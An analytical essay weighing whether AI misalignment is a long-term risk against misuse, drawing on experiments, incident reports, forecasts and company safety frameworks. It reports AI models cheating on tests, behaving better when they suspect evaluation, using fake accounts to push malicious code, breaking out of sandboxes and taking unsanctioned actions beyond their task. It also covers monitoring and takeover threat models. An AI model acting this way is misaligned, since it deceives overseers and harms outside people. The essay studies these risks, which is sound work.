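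Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversations like those used in the training, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, and so did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. As with the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, this probably worked because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules.

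Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined GPT-4o models trained on 6,000 invented examples of cheating on programming tests, and a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. All the models scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment. However, a pattern of internal activity that the researchers had linked to misalignment was stronger in the GPT-4o models that cheated. The researchers also found a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a model that had become broadly misaligned.

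The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI's main test consisted of questions, while much of the misbehaviour at Anthropic appeared when the model was working as an agent. The starting model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training is uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. They also looked for training schedules that would teach the narrow task equally well and keep the model better aligned, but found no strong examples.

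These experiments are good evidence that small failures can grow into larger ones. They also suggest that developers who notice the cheating can prevent much of the spread with little effort. But they don't show that the models acquired a lasting objective. A model that calls for enslaving humanity in one conversation and gives a decent recipe in the next isn't obviously planning anything.

### The case that today's models are a poor guide

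Current models may not have goals stable enough for their failures to be meaningfully compared with a takeover. Small changes to a question can reverse a model's answer, whereas a system plotting a takeover would have to keep the same goal over time. Anthropic said it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals" that would make sabotage more likely.

Tests designed for superintelligence can therefore mislead when researchers run them on current models. Suppose a tester tells a model to keep a factory running at all costs, then lets it find an engineer's password and an email saying that the engineer will switch the model off at noon. If the model uses the password to lock the engineer out, the tester may report an instinct for self-preservation. But the tester supplied both the motive and the means, and the model may only have done what seemed expected in the scenario. The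 result shows that training hasn't taught the model to handle conflicting instructions reliably, which is a real but much more ordinary fault.

The sceptic can add that the word "misaligned" encourages this confusion because it is so broad. They can also argue that calling every failed training run an early sign of rebellion could make people less likely to listen to warnings if a model with real long-term aims appeared.

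This criticism applies well to invented scenarios, but less well to incidents in which nobody wrote a story about shutdown or survival. In a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the aim was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Fooling a stranger with invented people is closer to what a takeover would require than editing a test file is. But the model was pursuing a goal the testers had given it, and that goal ended with the test.

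Four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real outside systems, are weaker evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If the models would have stopped on learning this, the intrusions were mistakes. However, Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, which suggests that false information was not the whole explanation.

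Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. It reports that biased reasoning has become less common in successive models, and thinks better training is responsible. That supports the sceptic's view that some of these failures are temporary. But Anthropic also says its checks before release hadn't shown misalignment this severe, so the sceptic can't rely too heavily on checks that find no problems.

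Unstable aims may also protect people less than the sceptic hopes. A company can supply the continuity a model lacks by giving an agent a two-year project and notes that carry over from day to day. If the agent scores better by hiding bad news, it can keep hiding it for two years without any deep attachment to the goal.

### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are a useful test of how far away catastrophe is because they specifically address catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April 2026 it still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

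In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of the company's safety reports in detail, tentatively agrees (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the "low" rating. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little damage, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of what remains. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than it can detect.

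Outside scrutiny of the August report was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

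For example, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 5.5%, a bit over half the true rate. If it suspects 95% of them, they will measure about 1.5%, roughly a seventh of the true rate, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

A small experiment suggests something like this can happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes giving models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly changed the previous version's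 rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of such tasks, but seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they suspect they are being tested. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

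A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, which would make the test understate the danger. A model that believes nothing around it is real may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, as may have happened when Claude models broke into real systems that they had been told were simulated. In that case the test would exaggerate the danger.

The UK institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models do better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum gives the possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Researchers could tell these apart by suppressing the internal activity that represents suspicion of being tested, then repeating the tests. If the models still behaved well, and cheating in ordinary use kept falling as tasks got longer, that would be strong evidence that today's failures are fading. Evidence against this would be an unintended aim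 that reappeared across unrelated tasks and persisted after retraining, or broad misalignment from a normal training run with no documents about cheating and no specially chosen tasks.

Today's failures still differ in kind from catastrophic misalignment, but not by enough to justify classing misalignment as a long-term risk. Current models can deceive, cooperate and break into systems in pursuit of an objective nobody intended, but no one has shown that they keep such an objective from one task to the next.

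### When AI might be able to escape human control

Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will escape. A system capable of a takeover might not attempt one, or might attempt one and fail, so the forecasts are better read as estimates of when the danger could begin.

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow change, publishes some of the earliest forecast dates for several AI milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is, roughly, an AI so good that the company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task, and is the milestone most relevant to AI escaping control.

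The forecast dates have moved a lot within a year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains one of the forecasters' methods, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI multiplied programmers' speed by 2, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20.

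The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, until May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast by August, the excess would have to grow 95-fold, and with five-month doublings the date would be about May 2029. So the date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to how useful AI is today.

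In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

Broader surveys have produced much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, as *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) also notes. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled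 view.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel began in 2025, asked the experts about 2030 instead. On average, they gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks.

| Forecast | Made in | What AI would be able to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, asked about tasks | 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
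| AI researchers, asked about occupations | 2023 | Fully automate every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2025 | Match the "rapid" scenario | About 23% by 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Replace a leading company's programmers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
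| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually every mental task | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The rows measure different things, so the forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. The earliest dates also come from a small group of people who worry a great deal about AI and talk to each other, and the latest dates come from a three-year-old survey.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six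 to 18.

The AI Futures Project has made errors in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and later revised that to 75%. That is slower than they expected, but still very fast.

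### Is progress speeding up?

One long-running measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the historical rate, and about 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate.

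The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. The model was ahead of the trend, though a single model's score can be a lucky jump.

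The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts most in response to evidence about AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but said it would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could keep accelerating, which is the main reason to expect the later milestones soon after the earlier ones.

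Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before, and extrapolated from there in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The forecasters' main model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
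| Trend in the speed-up of research for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster AI company staff say they work | Mid-2028 |

The five methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement to within about 18 months is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about its own work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

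The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of one this large by November was less than 4%. This mismatch is evidence against the model, but it's also some reason to doubt the result. The forecasters published quickly and say there may be errors, though they think it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusions.

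The forecast dates should move later if a better measurement puts Anthropic's speed-up near 1.3, or if a company automates most of its research and progress hardly accelerates because experiments still have to wait for computers. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has slowed development on purpose, the November forecast will have failed badly. People who expect decades should move their dates earlier if the speed-up keeps growing through 2027, or if AI starts doing whole jobs in ordinary organisations and not only tasks in tests.

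### What is left of "long-term"

Even if the median forecast is distant, the danger could arrive soon. Suppose the chance of AI becoming able to escape human control is the same every year until it happens. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that it happens within *t* years is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

| Median date, counting from 2026 | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
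| 3 years away (2029) | 69% | 99% |
| 21 years away (2047) | 15% | 48% |
| 90 years away (2116) | 4% | 14% |

Assuming a constant chance is crude. If the technology needs many more steps, the chance over the next few years is lower than the table shows, and if AI research is about to accelerate, it may be higher. But someone who accepts the 2047 median and dismisses the next five years altogether is probably overconfident. The researchers in the 2023 survey, who supplied that median, also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

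If the median is a few years away, "long-term" no longer describes when catastrophic misalignment could begin. It could still describe how long the harm would last, since human extinction or a permanent loss of control would never end. Misuse might still cause a catastrophe first, but a gap of a year or two would be a weak reason to call misuse near-term and misalignment long-term.

If the median is decades away, catastrophic misalignment would probably begin much later than catastrophic misuse with biological weapons or hacking, and "long-term" would be a fair description of when it begins. The term would still be a poor description of misalignment in general, because the flattery and the break-in have already happened.

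Even if catastrophic misalignment is a long-term risk, that wouldn't distinguish it from the most lasting kinds of misuse. The dictatorships that Forethought describes mostly depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts, and so does an AI takeover. Both dangers could therefore begin around the time such AI arrives, whether that is in 2028 or 2060.

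## How priorities change if the pairing fails

Pairing misuse with the near term and misalignment with the long term affects what people work on. A government that accepts the pairing will probably spend its money on countering fraud, hacking and biological weapons, and leave misalignment to its successors. Amodei gave the US Senate similar advice in 2023. A foundation that cares mostly about future generations may accept the same pairing but, among AI risks, fund only work on misalignment and leave misuse to the police.

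Both the government and the foundation would neglect misalignment that is already doing harm, such as flattery by chatbots and cheating by agents. The government thinks misalignment can wait, and the foundation thinks the present harm is too small. They would also neglect misuse that could last for generations, such as a dictatorship run with AI, because it seems remote to the government and the foundation leaves misuse to others.

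### When to start work on a distant danger

Work on catastrophic misalignment may not be able to wait, even if the danger is decades away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of such work does the most good. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have moved on to another, or that someone else would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

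Other work is more valuable the earlier people do it. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruits can bring in more recruits, and Ord thought one early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end doesn't speed it up much. Ord was least sure how much this need for sequence mattered, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

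He concluded that people should begin mainly with recruitment, training and working out what to aim for, and leave most direct research until the danger was closer. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the danger was credible or give the subject academic standing.

That advice gives some support to people who want to leave misalignment for later, but it depends on how distant the danger is. In 2014 Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. The two dates refer to slightly different things and are only two years apart, but because twelve years have passed, the danger is now about 12 years away instead of about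 26.

Ord's 80% range for the date runs from 3 to 100 years from now, so every year of delay makes it more likely that the work will come too late. If the date were certain, people could subtract the lead time from it and safely do something else until the work had to start.

Suppose again that the chance of dangerous AI arriving is the same every year until it arrives, with a median arrival time *m* years away, and that work finished after it arrives is worthless. Waiting *d* years then multiplies the chance of finishing in time by 0.5^(*d*/*m*), so the later work has to be at least 2^(*d*/*m*) times as good to justify the delay.

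| Median arrival of dangerous AI | Fall in the chance of finishing in time after a four-year delay | How good the delayed work must be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years away (roughly what Ord assumed in 2014) | 9% | 1.1 times as good |
| 12 years away (Ord's median in 2026) | 21% | 1.26 times as good |
| 3 years away | 60% | 2.5 times as good |

In 2014 a researcher could reasonably expect to do work 10% better by waiting four years. An improvement to two and a half times as good would be hard to expect, although AI research assistants might make it possible.

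Ord doesn't think anyone can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AI is already changing the world. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he also warns against planning only for an early date. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years, such as writing an influential book, keeps about 80% of its expected value. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would presumably put that figure much lower. Ord suspects that the world does too little to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival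 has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

The same reasoning applies to misuse. Suppose an army signs a contract in 2029 for robot soldiers that will arrive in 2034. No one can use them in a coup before 2034, but the contract may determine whether they obey the law or the president. Anyone who wants to influence that decision has to start before 2029, and probably several years before, because the legislature must first agree on what the contract should say about obedience.

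### A way to compare the risks

Lead time shows when work has to start but not which work is worth the most. A simple estimate is:

value of one more unit of work = chance of the harm × size of the harm × fraction of the risk removed

A unit might be a year's work by a small team. The fraction depends on how hard the problem is and how many people are already working on it, and it is zero if the work comes too late. The figures in this table are invented, and the sizes are relative to the harm from early misalignment.

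| Risk | Example | Chance | Size | Fraction removed | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early misuse | A very large hacking campaign | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Late misalignment | An AI takeover | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Early misalignment | Another break-in by agents trying to pass a test | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lasting misuse | A dictatorship run with AI | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

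A government that accepts the pairing funds work on early misuse, in this case hacking, where each unit is worth 0.01. The foundation funds work on late misalignment, where each unit is worth 0.05. Neither considers lasting misuse, where a unit is worth 0.06, or early misalignment, where a unit is worth 0.01.

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if it is easier to reduce. Multiplying chance by size gives an expected harm of 50 for late misalignment and 30 for lasting misuse. Work on lasting misuse still prevents more expected harm, because each unit of work removes twice as large a share of the risk. That could be true of a problem few people have worked on, where the easy and obvious measures are still available.

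The advantage wouldn't last if everybody acted on it, because each further unit would remove less of the risk as the cheap measures ran out. Once a unit removed less than about 0.17% of the risk, down from 0.2%, the next unit would do more good on late misalignment. A funder with plenty of money would therefore end up supporting both.

Work on one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment techniques make AI more useful to a would-be dictator. If a unit of alignment work raised the expected harm from lasting misuse by 0.1%, it would do 0.03 of damage, and its net value would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. A funder who treated alignment and dictatorship as separate subjects belonging to separate periods could easily miss this.

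### How easily the ranking changes

If the chance of lasting misuse is 2% instead of 3%, work on it is worth 0.04 and late misalignment becomes the top priority. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for something that has never happened.

Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover differ by much more than that. If we use Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence arrives, a unit of work on late misalignment is worth 0.10 to 0.20. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk might be zero, in which case the work is worth nothing, at least for that purpose.

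Two people can agree on every date and probability and still have opposite priorities, because the size of the harm is partly a moral judgement. A figure of 1,000 probably includes harm to people who haven't been born yet. Someone who counts only people alive today might put both late misalignment and lasting misuse at 50. Work on them would then be worth 0.0025 and 0.003, and both of the early risks would rank higher.

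When a ranking is fragile, a funder can pay for better estimates. Suppose a funder can fund 100 units of work and thinks the chance of lasting misuse is equally likely to be 2% or 3%. On average, a unit of work is worth 0.05 whether it goes to lasting misuse or to late misalignment, so the whole budget is worth 5. If the funder could learn the right figure first, each remaining unit would be worth 0.06 if the figure was 3% and 0.05 if it was 2%, or 0.055 on average. It would therefore be worth using up to nine units to find out. Ord would call this course setting, which he wanted people to do early. However, it is hard to find research that could settle such a question.

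Another response is to spread the money, as Ord recommends when dates are uncertain. The fragility is a good reason not to put a whole budget into whatever ranks first, but it doesn't justify returning to the pairing, because the formula doesn't include the label "misuse" or "misalignment". The date matters mainly because it affects whether the work can be finished in time.

### When work on today's failures helps later

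Work on early misalignment has a low value in the table, but some of it should also help prevent a catastrophe. Let *c* be the benefit of a unit of this work against late misalignment, as a share of the benefit from a unit of direct work. The early work is then worth 0.01 + 0.05*c* in total, compared with 0.05 for direct work, so it is the better choice only if *c* is more than 80%.

That is a high bar, and some projects will clear it easily while others fall far short. A filter that stops one chatbot from praising bad business plans will probably be useless against a system that is secretly working against its developer. A method for spotting agents that tamper with their own tests should be more useful later, since experiments have found that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave much more broadly. But a future system that knew about the method might avoid whatever it detects. General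 resources, such as trained researchers, tools for examining a model's internal activity, and a habit of reporting failures, will probably carry over best. Ord makes much the same point about money and political influence, which people can redirect when they find they were wrong about the danger.

The 80% threshold also assumes that direct work on a takeover is as useful today as it will ever be. If it is worth only a tenth as much today, as Ord suggested for specific research in 2014, a unit of that work is worth 0.005. Work on early misalignment, where researchers can see the failure they are trying to fix, would then be twice as valuable even if none of it carried over.

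If dangerous AI is only a few years away, nearsightedness matters much less, because the dangerous systems will probably resemble the ones researchers already have. But much of the direct work would then be studying today's systems, and it would be hard to distinguish early misalignment work from late misalignment work.

The same calculation applies to misuse. Work on early misuse is worth 0.01 in itself and direct work on lasting misuse is worth 0.06, so the early work is better only if more than 83% of the benefit carries over. Vetting customers stops some criminals but won't stop a president who controls the company. Protecting a model's weights from thieves helps more against lasting misuse, since a usurper might steal them too. Limits on what a company's leaders can do with its models would help the most, but they do little about ordinary fraud.

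### What the law and the companies prioritise

The main European rules for advanced AI don't sort risks by date. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how makers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always consider four risks. Three are mainly about misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (though accidents count too), large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code treats misalignment as one possible source of these risks, not as a separate risk.

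Signatories also have to look for further risks. The Code's examples include public mental health and concentration of power. A chatbot that flatters people with delusions would belong under public mental health, and a coup carried out with AI under concentration of power. So some of the clearest cases that the pairing leaves out are on the Code's longer list of examples, but not among the four risks that every signatory must consider. (Agents that break out of a test fit better under loss of control.)

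The Code treats how long a harm lasts separately from how fast it happens. Companies are to consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and whether it could happen faster than anyone could respond. A risk can have either feature or both, whether or not a person intends the harm.

The companies' own frameworks for severe risks use similar categories.

| Framework | Mainly misuse | Mainly misalignment | Could involve either |
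|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Loss of control | |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that automates research |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Stealth and awareness of its own situation | AI that speeds up or automates AI research |
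| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation | Loss of control | |

OpenAI once came fairly close to putting the pairing into practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracked biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. The company put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards into a separate group of "research categories", which it said did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The research group included most of what a misaligned system would need to escape control, but it also included nuclear and radiological risks, so the split wasn't purely between misuse and misalignment.

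In May 2026 OpenAI listed loss of control beside weapons and hacking in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and a Californian law. It still called most of its risk levels for loss of control exploratory. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, partly because its Astra model had come close to its critical threshold for hacking ability.

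On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In about a year and a half, the company had gone from mostly researching these behaviours to setting up a procedure for disclosing them.

Anthropic's policy includes a risk that is hard to call either near-term or long-term. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems whose sabotage could irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. If the sabotage happened in 2027 and the catastrophe in 2035, people who waited until the catastrophe was near to start work would be years too late to prevent the sabotage.

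Google separates misuse and misalignment more than the others do, covering them in separate chapters with different defences. Its misuse checks mostly apply when it releases a model to outsiders, whereas its misalignment checks also cover risky uses inside the company, because a misaligned model can cause harm without outside users. Google watches for models that are stealthy and aware enough that it can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". It classes this as a risk of significant harm, a grade below the severe harm it associates with weapons and with AI that speeds up AI research.

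Anthropic and Google disagree about how to guard against misuse by their own people. This matters for lasting misuse because some of Forethought's coup scenarios begin inside an AI company. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should have controls strong enough to stop even their chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff use the models. This is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all such advice on its own. Google says background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to deal with insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, hacking or manipulation. Those measures may well stop a disgruntled engineer but are much less likely to stop the person who decides who gets access.

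Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use levels of capability in place of dates, so they don't have to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive. This works well for defences that they can switch on quickly, but badly for those that take a long time to build. Google therefore sets alert thresholds a little below its critical ones. But if an alert came six months before a model reached the critical level, and the necessary security took two years to build, the company would have to hold the model back for 18 months or go ahead without the security, unless it had started work before the alert. Anthropic has started some of this work early. Anthropic (2026) reports that by April it had launched ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

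These documents don't show how much each company spends on each risk. A risk with its own chapter might have three people working on it, and one that shares a chapter might have fifty. Ord, who knows many of the people involved, says it is hard to know the full range of work even among specialists on advanced AI. That makes the "fraction removed" in the formula harder to estimate, because it depends on how much others are already doing.

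### Whether concern about the future crowds out the present

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI does now. If they are right, a funder who added catastrophic misalignment to the agenda could make it harder to deal with flattery, bias and fraud.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others read about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. In a University of Zurich article on the study, Gilardi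 says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias. It is weak evidence on the more serious version, because survey respondents can call every risk very important, while a minister with room for only one AI bill has to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

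The two concerns plausibly help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on public policy, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They say people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who worry about an AI takeover need the public's concern about present harm, because it is the concern most likely to get laws passed.

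Such laws may also reduce the later danger, depending on what they contain. An age limit for companion chatbots might protect many teenagers but would do nothing about a coup or a takeover. A duty to report serious incidents would help with all three. Under the EU AI Office's Code, for example, a company normally has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The deadlines are the same whether or not a person intended the harm. The company must also investigate the cause, and the reports could give regulators evidence about dangers that haven't yet done much harm.

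The critics' best reply is that budgets and political attention are limited even when sympathy isn't. A researcher who spends the year on sabotage by AI can't spend it on loan-scoring software. Computing power is also limited, and according to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring after the break-in has an overhead of about 20%, which the company could use for something else. But this kind of competition isn't unique to present and future risks. Work on fraud also competes with work on biological weapons, and few people would say that one distracts from the other.

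How much the concerns compete for resources depends on how much they can share. Suppose a regulator has 12 inspectors and wants to test new models for flattery, for help with weapons, and for sabotage. Working separately, the three teams would need four, six and five people, three more in total than the regulator has. But each team includes two people who only negotiate access to unreleased models and maintain the test equipment. If the teams share one such pair, they need 11 people, and the regulator can run all three sets of tests. If a minister assigns sabotage to another agency on the grounds that it is a long-term problem, that agency will have to hire its own pair.
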